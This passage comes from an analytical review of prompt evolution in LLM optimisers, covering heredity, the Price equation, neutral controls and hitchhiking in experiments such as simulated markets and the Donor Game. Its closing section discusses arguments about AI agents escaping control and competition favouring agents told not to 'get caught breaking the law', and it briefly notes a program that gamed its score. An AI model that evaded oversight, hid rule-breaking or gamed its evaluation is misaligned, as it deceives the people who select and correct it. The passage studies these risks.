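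A rising average does not establish heredity. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated markets of 20 agents that differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new agent with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt. When wrong answers cost money, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Some of this rise could have happened even if new agents did not resemble their parents, because bankruptcy removed inaccurate agents while accurate ones stayed. Since every new agent's parent is known, a regression of offspring accuracy on parent accuracy could separate inheritance from the effect of bankruptcies.

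### ELMER and the size of a mutation

Siper and colleagues' system, ELMER, allows very precise comparisons between parents and offspring. It evolves descriptions of trading strategies in ordinary language. A model rewrites a description and translates it into a program, which runs on past market prices. At each time step, the program outputs four yes-or-no signals for opening and closing trades. The behavioural displacement between parent and child is the share of time steps at which their signals differ.

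Siper and colleagues trained the model on successful trading programs that they had damaged step by step. They reversed the order of the steps so that the model learned edits that improve a program. They labelled each edit as low, medium or high strength according to its displacement, with boundaries at 0.165 and 0.466. A second stage of training favoured rewrites whose displacement matched the requested strength.

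The rank correlation between requested strength and actual displacement was 0.310 after the first stage and 0.824 after both. When the model received the strength labels without training that tied them to measured behaviour, the correlation was only 0.018. Telling a model to make a "small" change may therefore do little to control how much behaviour changes.

The researchers ran 252 searches of 1,000 evaluations each, covering seven ways of making mutations, three search algorithms and three markets. Among mutations with a displacement of 0.25 or less, rewrites in ordinary language kept more of the parent's fitness than direct edits to the code, and caused severe losses less often (9% of cases compared with 14%). Two offspring can therefore depart equally far from their parent's actions but keep very different amounts of its fitness.

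Part of this advantage probably comes from training, since the language model had learned from edits that improved programs, whereas a hand-designed procedure made the direct code edits. A fairer comparison is with a model that had the same training but wrote code instead of descriptions. The language rewrites generally preserved more fitness than this model's edits too, though less consistently. The result is promising for prompts but doesn't establish that offspring prompts behave like their parents, because a trading program always gives the same signals for the same data, while a language model may respond to the same prompt in several ways.

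Smaller mutations make offspring more like their parents, which raises h², but they also produce fewer differences between prompts, which limits S. Making mutations smaller therefore doesn't always help, since selection has very little variation to act on when a lineage consists of nearly perfect copies.

### Passing text along without selection

Transmission chains show what repeated rewriting does by itself. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text, passed the result to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this for 50 steps. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran each combination five times and measured the texts' toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

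Toxicity quickly converged to nearly zero. The spread of positivity changed little when the models rephrased the texts, but changed more under the two looser instructions. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened the texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral-8x7B lengthened them.

The first step often predicted the rest of the chain poorly. When the models took inspiration from the texts, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

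Perez and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a property's final value from its starting value. It has the same form as the line for parents and offspring but spans 50 steps. If the line has slope s and intercept I, repeated chains should converge on I / (1 − s), which the researchers call an attractor. They define its strength as 1 − s. Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it.

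A slope that is close to 1 over one generation can be very low over 50. If the slope is 0.98 in every generation, the slope over 50 generations is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If it is 0.9 in every generation, the slope over 50 is about 0.005, so almost no trace of the original differences remains.

Real chains may change less smoothly than this calculation assumes. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) followed one story through 50 rewrites. The story alternated between periods of no change and sudden changes, and its meaning varied little from step 14 to step 41. The word "magic" lasted through almost all the rewrites, while "learn" soon disappeared.

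These texts were stories and abstracts, not prompts, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the particular attractors may not apply to current optimisers. The general problem probably still applies, because prompt optimisers also feed a model's rewrites back to it. Selection can hold a scored trait away from its attractor, as in the invented example that levels off at 50%. It doesn't do this for an unscored trait, such as a polite tone or a rarely needed warning, unless that trait is tied to a scored one, so over a long lineage the unscored trait will tend to drift towards the rewriting model's attractor. Copying part of a prompt exactly and rewriting only the rest would stop the text of that part from drifting.

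### The same prompt on a newer model

The problem with moving prompts between InstructGPT and GPT-3 can also arise when a newer model replaces an old one. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company that must replace the models behind its products roughly every 12 months and adapts the existing prompt each time.

Better models can still lose some of their predecessors' behaviour. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares versions of models that use the same prompt to judge search results. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the items the older version had judged correctly. With a second prompt, this share was much higher in nearly every model family.

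Heredity weakens when a new model shrinks the differences between prompts' scores or changes their ranking. An overall change in accuracy doesn't by itself weaken it. If the new model raises every prompt's score by ten points, the best prompts remain the best, and earlier selection is still useful. The most direct test would score many prompts on both the old and new models and regress the new scores on the old ones.

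Most experiments test whether a prompt's gains carry over, and their results vary. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested 49 transfers of prompts between models on chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found less benefit with 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Transferred prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. The receiving model gave the same answer as with its ordinary prompt 90.4% of the time, so most answers depended on the model rather than the prompt. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped two other models, but the gains were generally smaller, and a few prompts did worse than the ones they replaced.

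Transfer can also depend on which model receives the prompt. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) evolved system prompts for more varied creative writing. On three models, transferred prompts produced 84% to 112% of the diversity and novelty gains from searching directly on each model. On a fourth, the small Qwen3-1.7B, they produced only 64% to 67% of the diversity gain. A likely explanation for the mixed results is that useful advice about a task transfers better than a correction for one model's mistakes.

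### Prompts rebuilt from successful answers

Promptbreeder's Lamarckian operator has a language model rebuild a prompt from correct worked solutions. A prompt made this way may share almost no wording with its parent yet behave like it, because the model works from the parent's behaviour.

A new prompt written from its parent's solutions can inherit only the behaviour that appears in them. Suppose the parent prompt tells the model to ask for missing information, but every sampled question was complete. The solutions then contain no sign of this rule, so the new prompt will probably omit it. The solutions also reflect habits that come from the model's weights and would appear with any prompt. Writing these habits into every new prompt makes the offspring of different parents more alike, which lowers the slope of the parent-offspring regression.

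When offspring prompts are built only from correct solutions, a parent that solves 60% of problems passes on the methods that worked and none of the failures, so its offspring may do better than it did. If the gain is the same for all parents, it raises the intercept of the regression of offspring scores on parent scores and leaves the slope unchanged. To measure heredity, an experimenter would rebuild several prompts from each of many parents and score them on new questions, including some that call for rarely used instructions.

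Hintze tested a related kind of inheritance in which a language model trains its child on text the parent has written. The child copied its parent's program almost exactly but acquired only part of the parent's knowledge, and the process needed billions of tokens. Inheritance through a rebuilt prompt is much easier because the same trained model can use the new prompt, so the text doesn't have to carry the knowledge in the weights.

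### Text copied between lineages

Prompts can also acquire text from outside their own line of descent. One way is crossover, as in a genetic algorithm that Zhu and colleagues tested. If both parents are known, the offspring can still be compared with the parents' average, as in the robot study.

Unrecorded copying is harder to handle. If someone pastes a paragraph from another team's prompt into a new prompt, the new prompt may behave more like the other team's than like its recorded parent. A regression on the recorded parent will miss this resemblance and underestimate how much behaviour has passed between prompts.

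Widespread copying also reduces the differences between lineages. Perez and colleagues arranged ten agents in networks and had each one write a new story from its neighbours' stories for ten generations. The stories became similar fastest when every agent received stories from all the others, more slowly when the agents formed two groups, and slowest when they formed a ring. The result is preliminary because each network was run only five times, but it matches earlier findings about how information spreads among people. Free copying would let a useful instruction reach many prompts quickly, but it would leave fewer differences for selection to act on.

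A copied passage may not produce the same behaviour in a new prompt. An experimenter could test this by inserting the passage into many unrelated prompts and comparing each prompt's behaviour with and without it. A passage that has a similar effect in every prompt can carry a trait from one lineage to another, but one whose effect depends on the surrounding instructions may spread widely without reproducing the behaviour.

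## Telling selection apart from chance and from the model's own bias

Selection is only one possible reason that a population's prompts score better from one generation to the next. The rewriting model may improve nearly every prompt it receives, in which case scores would rise even if prompts were copied at random. In a small population, the better prompts may also leave more copies by luck. The cause matters because changing the selection criterion should redirect a trend produced by selection, while a trend produced by the rewriting model will probably continue until someone changes the model or its instructions.

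### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, published an equation that splits any evolutionary change into selection and a remainder. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is any measurable trait of a parent, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. A parent's fitness w is its number of offspring divided by the average number for all parents. Δz is the average trait value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own value.

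The first term, which Gardner calls selection, is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term, transmission, is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

Suppose four prompts lead a model to use 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens per answer, and that every rewrite adds 20 tokens.

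| Prompt | Tokens per answer | Offspring | Tokens per answer in each offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 120 |
| B | 200 | 1 | 220 |
| C | 300 | 1 | 320 |
| D | 400 | 0 | none |

The parents average 250 tokens. They leave one offspring each on average, so w is each parent's number of offspring. Weighting the parents by their offspring gives an average of (2 × 100 + 200 + 300 + 0) / 4 = 175. This is 75 below the plain average, so the selection term is −75. The transmission term is (2 × 20 + 20 + 20 + 0) / 4 = 20. The new average should be 250 − 75 + 20 = 195, and the four offspring do average 195.

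Comparing only the two averages gives a fall of 55 tokens, which understates how strongly selection favoured short answers. If each rewrite had added 75 tokens, the average would have stayed at 250 and the comparison would have shown no sign of selection.

The selection term also equals a slope multiplied by a variance. In the example, a prompt has 0.6 fewer offspring for every extra 100 tokens it uses, so the slope is −0.006 per token. The variance in token use is 12,500, and the product is again −75. If all four prompts used the same number of tokens, the variance would be zero and selection could not change the average, however strong the penalty on long answers.

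*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) describes the equation's second term as covering everything beyond selection. For prompts, this includes mutation bias, the steady change that the rewriting model introduces by itself. It also includes any effect of harder test questions or a new version of the answering model. The term therefore isolates mutation bias only if the questions and the answering model stay the same between generations, or if an experimenter corrects for the changes.

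Some critics dismiss the equation as a tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Frank accepts the word "tautology" but points out that much of statistics also consists of rewriting a quantity in a more useful form. Gardner defends the equation as a definition of selection. Neither treats it as a forecast. Unlike the breeder's equation, it divides up a change that has already happened, and the covariance may be quite different in the next generation.

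### One trend with three possible causes

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows that a trend can mislead. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations and tracked how unpredictable their songs were. Each new singer learned from five singers of the previous generation.

In the first simulation, learners preferred teachers with more predictable songs and reproduced those songs without bias. In the second, they chose teachers at random but slightly simplified what they heard. In the third, they preferred teachers with elaborate songs, but simplified so much that the songs became more predictable anyway. The three graphs of the average song look almost identical, even though selection caused the trend in the first simulation, was absent in the second and worked against the trend in the third.

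Biologists can often infer selection from a steady trend because DNA copying is faithful and mutations are random with respect to their usefulness, so the transmission term is usually close to zero. Nettle argues that this inference fails for human culture because people forget, simplify and embellish in consistent directions. The inference is at least as unsafe for prompts, since many optimisers tell the model to improve the text. Prompt evolution could also plausibly resemble Nettle's third simulation. An optimiser that breaks ties in favour of shorter prompts may still produce longer ones if each rewrite adds more text than selection removes.

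Ancestry is easier to record for prompts than for songs. Nettle says that selection in culture can be identified only by measuring who influenced whom, which is very difficult with people. An optimiser that gives each prompt one or two parents can record those parents and each prompt's number of offspring, so calculating both terms takes little more than measuring the trait.

### Ruling out chance

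The selection term can differ from zero even when parents are chosen at random. In the four-prompt example, if someone draws a parent by lot for each of the four offspring, and can draw the same prompt more than once, there are 256 equally likely outcomes. In 35 of them (about 14%), the chosen parents average 175 tokens or fewer, so a selection term of −75 would not be unusual by chance. With 20 prompts and the same spread of token use, a fall that large would be about three standard deviations from the expected value and very rare.

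Biologists call such accidental changes drift. Gardner removes drift from the equation by defining fitness as a parent's expected number of offspring, averaged over all possible outcomes of the draw. In the lottery all four prompts have the same expected fitness, so the selection term is zero. Researchers can't observe expected fitness in a single run, but they can estimate it because they know the optimiser's selection rule. They can rescore the same prompts on fresh questions many times, apply the rule each time, and count how often each prompt becomes a parent.

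Drift also makes a run less informative. If one prompt happens to leave many descendants, they will resemble one another, and 20 similar prompts from one run provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones. It is therefore safest to repeat the run several times and treat each run as a single observation when comparing results.

### Neutral conditions

A neutral condition is a control run in which a model rewrites prompts as usual, but the ones to copy are chosen at random. With no selection, any consistent change over many runs must come from mutation bias or a change in the test. Population geneticists use the same idea as a null model, which describes what should happen without selection.

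*Neutral evolution* (2011) examines whether this null model also works for changes in language. One argument for using it in genetics is that researchers can measure reproduction and mutation separately, which is harder to do for words. Linguists disagree, for example, about whether an easily pronounced form spreads because selection favours it, or whether speakers keep producing it through a kind of mutation and social prestige determines whether it spreads. With prompts, experimenters can set the rate of copying themselves and measure how the rewriting model changes each text, so the null model suits prompts better than natural language.

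The simplest neutral condition is a chain in which each text has exactly one offspring. Every text then has the same fitness, so the selection term is zero and all the change comes from transmission. Perez and colleagues used such chains for stories and abstracts, and Gurkan and colleagues used them for programs. The program chains show that mutation bias can be repeatable as well as strong, since 30 chains with the same instruction gave very similar results. But a bias measured this way may not hold for a later version of the model, because Perez and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change an attractor's position and strength.

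However, prompts in a chain do not compete for places. To match a population under selection, a neutral run needs the same number of prompts and the same amount of copying, because both affect drift and how many times a model rewrites the text.

Independent sampling, which Oved and colleagues used, is a different kind of control because it keeps one round of selection but removes inheritance. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared systems that evolve programs against two simple methods, independent sampling and a sequential version of it. The tests covered four areas, including mathematical bounds and machine-learning competitions. With equal budgets, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat the evolutionary system in every setting.

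Like the small margins that Oved and colleagues found, these results suggest that much of these systems' success comes from the model's existing knowledge and from selecting the best attempt once. Each independent attempt starts afresh, so the results don't measure mutation bias, which can be too small to notice in one rewrite but large after 20. An evolutionary system could fail to beat independent sampling and still be under strong selection.

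### Cooperation without a neutral control

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, show how hard a trend is to interpret without this control. They had language-model agents play the Donor Game, in which an agent gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has.

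Each population had 12 agents, which started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. No agent met the same partner twice, so agents could benefit from being generous only through their reputation. A donor learned how much the recipient had given in the previous round, and could trace the chain of earlier donations back as far as three rounds.

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, every agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before playing. After each generation, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and were told to modify this advice and create their own. The experiment ran for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

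| Model | Average resources over the generations | Change in donations per generation, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose, with large differences between runs | +4.35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable rise; several runs improved and then crashed | +1.23% |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | −1.65% |

Even with Claude, cooperation developed in only three of the five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may fail when initial generosity is below some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one.

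Selection may have contributed to the rise in generosity with Claude. In six generations of the best Claude run, the agents that survived were more generous than the ones that didn't, compared with only two generations of the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes call this effect quite weak. They also found that new agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from in the Claude run, and less generous in the GPT-4o run. Mutation bias would produce this pattern, and they say their experiment can't rule it out.

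In this case, the bias may come from reasoning about the game rather than from an unconscious habit of style. The agents were given the rules, the goal and the condition for survival, and new agents were shown which strategies had earned the most. A model might write a more cooperative strategy simply because it inferred that cooperation would earn more.

A neutral version of the experiment would choose the six survivors at random. It should still present their strategies as the advice of the best performers, since changing that description might change how the model rewrites the strategies. An agent's donations also depend on its partners. A survivor with an unchanged strategy may give more when generous newcomers join the population, and this increase would appear in the transmission term too. Vallinder and Hughes therefore propose testing new strategies against a fixed group of other agents.

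### Selection in a simulated market

Pilgrim and colleagues included a neutral condition in their market experiment. All 20 agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Extended thinking was off, so any working had to appear in the answer.

The original prompt described an assistant for an arithmetic-answering service and told it to submit a number. The same model rewrote this prompt 20 times to create the founders. It was told to vary the prompt and was allowed to change the structure and add or remove sentences and constraints. Unlike the players of the Donor Game, the agents and the rewriting model received no information about payments, results or bankruptcy, so they could not work out what would succeed.

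Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. The researchers ran three conditions:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and tokens were free.
- In the token market, each output token cost one unit, and wrong answers cost nothing.
- In the neutral condition, there was no money. Two agents chosen at random left each round, and any agent in the population could be the parent of a replacement.

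In both markets, an agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. Its replacement got a rewritten copy of a prompt from a survivor chosen at random among the five most profitable. To avoid losing money, an agent had to answer at least 80% of problems correctly in the accuracy market, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market.

Each condition had ten runs, with the same ten sets of problems. The table compares the first and last rounds. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real change, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The p-values here are corrected for the paper's 12 tests, because running many tests makes a false positive more likely.

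| Condition | Accuracy | p | Tokens per answer | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 0.016 | 312 to 443 | 0.016 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 0.020 | 309 to 160 | 0.016 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 0.117 | 310 to 383 | 0.129 |

Comparing each market with the neutral condition in the final round is more informative about selection. Accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market (p = 0.041) and significantly lower in the token market (p = 0.005). Token use was also significantly lower in the token market (p = 0.002), but it was not significantly higher in the accuracy market (443 tokens, compared with 383 in the neutral condition; p = 0.212). Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four market changes to selection and leave the rise in token use in the accuracy market unexplained.

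### How much of the accuracy gain came from selection

The neutral rise of 29 points is large for a control, and ten runs are too few to dismiss it. Its p-value was 0.039 before correction for multiple tests. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that they can't rule out some mutation bias towards longer, more careful answers. Such a bias is plausible, because a model trained on many descriptions of good assistants is likely to add advice about precision and showing one's work when it rewrites a prompt about arithmetic.

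Some of the rise could also be due to the choice of problems. Each run used only one problem per round, so comparing the first and last rounds means comparing ten problems with ten others. This doesn't affect comparisons between the three conditions, which all used the same problems.

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market. If the neutral rise came entirely from mutation bias, and that bias added as much accuracy in the accuracy market, selection would account for about 28 points, slightly less than half of the gain.

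But the model rewrote prompts far more often in the neutral condition than in the accuracy market. Each run had 20 places, and the number of agents in each condition implies about 19 replacements per run in the accuracy market, 49 in the token market and 48 in the neutral condition. If mutation bias grows in proportion to the number of rewrites, it would account for about 11 points of the accuracy market's gain, leaving roughly 46 for selection. Both calculations are crude, since percentages can't keep rising in a straight line towards 100. They suggest that selection was a major cause of the gain, but its share is quite uncertain.

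The evidence for selection is much clearer in the token market. It had almost the same number of replacements as the neutral condition, but accuracy moved in the opposite direction, falling to 10%. If the rewriting model generally tended to make prompts more careful, that would have worked against the fall.

Mutation bias may also vary with the prompt, in which case no neutral run can measure it exactly. Suppose every rewrite moves a prompt's token use 10% of the way towards 250. The four prompts average 250 tokens, so if all of them reproduce equally, the increases and decreases cancel out and a neutral run shows no bias. If selection favours the short prompts, as in the first example, the chosen parents average 175 tokens and the transmission term is +7.5. The same could have happened in the markets, where the rewriting model worked on quite different prompts from those in the neutral condition.

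A follow-up experiment could measure this directly by taking surviving prompts from each market, rewriting each one many times, and testing parents and offspring on the same problems. Pilgrim and colleagues have also published their prompts and transcripts, so others could calculate the two terms of the Price equation for each round. An agent that stays in the market would count as its own offspring with an unchanged prompt. Since each agent answers only one problem per round, both terms would be very noisy for accuracy but easier to estimate for token use.

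The accuracy market replaced only about one agent per place in 25 rounds, so a typical final prompt was probably at most one or two rewrites away from its founder. The market may have reached 94% mostly by selecting among its founding prompts, so the result gives little information about whether prompts can keep improving through a long series of small changes.

Turnover probably slowed because more and more agents passed the 80% needed to avoid losses. In the token market, the average agent still used 160 tokens in the last round, more than it could afford, so bankruptcies continued.

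Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as a deliberately simple demonstration. It used one model and one kind of problem, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot. The wording of an instruction strongly affected the program chains, so a different instruction might produce a different neutral trend.

### Correlated traits

The fall in accuracy in the token market is the most interesting result, because wrong answers earned as much as right ones, so selection did not act directly on accuracy. Accuracy fell as a correlated trait, a behaviour that changes because it is tied to another behaviour under selection. Without room to write out its working, the model usually got the multiplication wrong.

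Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy and average token use correlated at 0.82. The correlation was 0.82 in the accuracy market, 0.81 in the token market and 0.78 in the neutral condition. Since the link was nearly as strong without selection, it must come from how the model solves arithmetic problems rather than from either market's payment rule.

The Price equation measures this effect but does not explain it. Suppose the four prompts that use 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens have accuracies of 10%, 30%, 60% and 80%. Their average accuracy is 45%, or 27.5% when each prompt is weighted by its number of offspring. The selection term for accuracy is therefore −17.5 points, even though only token use affected reproduction. The covariance shows that less accurate prompts left more offspring, but it does not show that their low accuracy was the cause.

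Biologists often try to separate direct from indirect selection by relating fitness to several traits at once. This works poorly when two traits are as closely linked as accuracy and token use. An experiment that breaks this link would be more convincing. For example, if the agents had a calculator, they could give short, correct answers, and charging for tokens should reduce accuracy less. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest another variation, in which the market prices both traits.

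The experiment used arithmetic because researchers already knew that models solve arithmetic problems better when they write out the steps. It confirms that selection can act through a known correlation, but it doesn't show how often unknown correlations exist or how large their effects would be. Unknown correlations are the harder problem in practice, since someone who penalises one behaviour may have no reason to measure others that change with it.

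### Hitchhiking

Text that does not affect any behaviour under selection can also spread by hitchhiking, which means becoming common only because it is in the same prompt as text that is selected. Suppose prompt A, which leaves two of the four offspring, also asks for British spelling, and the rewriting model keeps this request. The share of prompts with the request rises from 25% to 50% in one generation, although spelling is unrelated to token use.

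An editor can remove a hitchhiking passage, but not a correlated trait, without changing the selected behaviour. Deleting the spelling request from A would not change its token use, whereas making the model show its working would raise both token use and accuracy.

The token market gave hitchhiking plenty of opportunity. Pilgrim and colleagues traced every final agent back to one of the 20 founders.

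| Condition | Founders with surviving descendants | Share of final agents from the leading founder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 6.7 | 32% |

In eight of the ten token runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral runs, which had almost the same number of replacements. The payment rule may explain why one lineage took over so often. An agent that used 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. Many founders therefore probably went bankrupt at about the same time, and their replacements could descend only from the few agents that used fewer tokens.

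Any other instruction in the winning founder's prompt would have spread too, including a tone of voice or a rule for cases that never arose in the test. Pilgrim and colleagues quote fragments of the final prompts, such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" in the token market, and "Double-check your calculations" in the accuracy market. These fit the two payment rules well, but the researchers picked them as illustrations. A list of fragments that became common but had no obvious connection to tokens would be more useful for finding hitchhikers.

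A strategy from the Donor Game contains a clearer example of text that selection could not have favoured directly. By the tenth generation, one Claude agent's strategy included an extra donation of 7% in the last 14% of rounds. Agents didn't know how many rounds there were, so they could never apply this rule. The agent may have inherited it along with more useful rules, or the model may have added it in the last rewrite. Strategies became more complex over the generations with all three models, including GPT-4o, whose agents became less generous. The extra complexity may therefore be due more to the way models rewrite advice than to any advantage in the game.

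Repeating the runs is a first test of whether a passage is hitchhiking. If similar wording becomes common in many separate token runs but not in neutral ones, selection is a likely cause. If it becomes common in the neutral runs too, mutation bias is more likely. Wording that takes over in only one run may have spread by chance from a founding prompt. A stronger test would be to delete the passage from many prompts and measure their token use again, which would show whether the passage affects the selected behaviour.

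A hitchhiking passage should drift over a long lineage, like other unscored text. In Hintze's lineages of tiny self-replicating models, the selected parts of the inherited program adapted while the rest drifted. But after only a few rewrites, as in the market experiment, most of a founder's text may still be recognisable.

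## Whether prompt populations evolve in Darwin's sense

In the token market, selection changed how a whole population of prompts behaved. Whether that counts as evolution in Darwin's sense depends on what the phrase requires. On Lewontin's conditions, the argument for prompts is short:

1. The prompts in a population lead a model to behave in different ways.
2. A rewritten prompt tends to produce behaviour like that of the prompt it came from.
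3. Some prompts leave more copies than others, partly because of the behaviour they produce.
4. The population therefore evolves by natural selection.

Variation is the easiest condition to meet, but prompts must differ in the answers they produce as well as in their wording. Hua and colleagues' paraphrases often got the same answers, so selection would have almost no effect on a population of such paraphrases. An optimiser meets the condition that some prompts are copied more than others by design, because its program copies those with high scores. The evidence is weakest for heredity. The experiments with ELMER and SAGE suggest that small rewrites often preserve performance, but neither measured how closely offspring prompts resemble their parents in behaviour.

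Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that future AI agents will meet all three conditions because they will differ in their goals and planning ability, developers will build new agents from old ones, and the more accurate or efficient agents will spread further. He counts any influence of one generation on the next as heredity, so OPRO's prompts would qualify, although they have no identifiable parents.

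In an appendix, Hendrycks follows Godfrey-Smith in stating the conditions more precisely. They apply to one trait at a time, and the trait must be part of the reason some individuals leave more information behind. By this standard, the prompts in the token market evolved short answers by natural selection, but not low accuracy, which was only correlated with short answers.

### Bias in the rewriting

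The appendix also includes a condition that the main argument leaves out. Offspring must retain the variation "without developmental bias", meaning the process of producing offspring must not itself push the trait in a particular direction. In prompt optimisers, the rewriting model's mutation bias makes this condition hard to meet.

Bias in how a model rewrites prompts can cancel the effect of selection. Prompts may vary, resemble their parents and leave different numbers of offspring, yet the average value of a trait won't change if each rewrite reverses the change produced by selection.

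Hendrycks says his conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a population that breaks the proviso may still evolve by natural selection, but this is no longer guaranteed. Elsewhere he writes that natural selection is "assured given basic conditions", which leaves only its intensity uncertain. That conclusion is premature for prompts, because the direction and strength of the rewriting model's bias are also uncertain.

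### From evolution to escape

A stronger claim is that prompt evolution could change prompts in ways its designers don't want and can't stop. This doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions, which don't specify who or what decides which individuals reproduce. Pedigree dogs meet the conditions, for example, even though breeders choose which dogs mate. The stronger claim also assumes that the designers don't control which prompts are copied, and it needs a reason to think that uncontrolled copying would favour behaviour they dislike.

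Hendrycks imagines competing companies giving AI agents goals with side-constraints, which could easily be lines in a system prompt. A careful company writes "don't break the law", and a less responsible one writes "don't get caught breaking the law". The looser instruction leaves its agent more options, so that agent will generally do better, and competitors will feel pressure to use agents like it.

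In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. They argue that he starts from Lewontin's minimal conditions, which cover any kind of selection, but draws conclusions about selfishness and dominance that hold only for blind selection, where no intelligent agent chooses what survives. Many dog breeds, for example, met the minimal conditions but became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

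Hendrycks had anticipated the objection, arguing that the people doing the selecting mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so it makes little difference whether one calls the process natural or artificial. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation, which became much safer under strong competition because passengers and regulators demanded safety. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

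Aviation shows that competition doesn't always favour looser rules, but the example depends on people noticing failures, and plane crashes can't be hidden. It is much harder to notice when an agent occasionally breaks the law, and customers who see only its good results would select for such agents. Control over copying protects against an unwanted trait only if the people who have that control can detect the trait and reject it without serious loss to themselves.

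The word "selfish" causes further confusion. Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that helps spread an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. A broad reading of this definition would cover a useful prompt that thousands of people copy. Boudry and Friederich point out that one could also describe cocker spaniels' genes as using floppy ears to manipulate people, but breeders' preferences already explain the ears.

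The label is more informative when a piece of text spreads without helping the people who copy it. For example, a prompt that includes the line "Tell the user to share this prompt with colleagues" might spread among office workers for that reason alone, but the line would give it no advantage in an optimiser that scores prompts on arithmetic.

### More and less Darwinian populations

Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Godfrey-Smith places populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are features that a population can have to varying degrees. Some populations are paradigm cases of natural selection and others are marginal. Most computer viruses are marginal because they multiply at different rates but have no source of new variation.

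The table applies the main dimensions to prompt optimisers.

| Dimension | Paradigm case | Prompt optimisers |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Accurate copying with rare errors | Exact for copied text; variable for rewritten text |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | From one word to a completely new prompt |
| Effect of small changes on fitness | Mostly gradual | Gradual on some tasks, abrupt on others |
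| Ancestry | A few parents, with separate branches | One or two parents in some systems, up to 20 in OPRO |
| Reason for success | The individual's own characteristics | The prompt's behaviour, plus luck in the test questions |
| Foresight | None | A model plans the changes and people choose the test |

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension. In their view, a process is less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it, and directing selection matters more than directing variation. In EvoPrompt, what GPT-3.5 has learned about sensible instructions directs the variation, and the researchers direct the selection by choosing the test that a prompt has to do well on.

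However, people can choose a test without foreseeing what will pass it. Fernando and colleagues chose GSM8K, but they did not plan for "SOLUTION" to win. Nobody wanted the database program that scored well by scheduling three of its 300 transactions. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that breeding can also have unintended results. For most of history, breeders knew nothing about the molecular basis of inheritance, and potato varieties sometimes turned out poisonous. They also warn that "domesticated" AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to be lethal.

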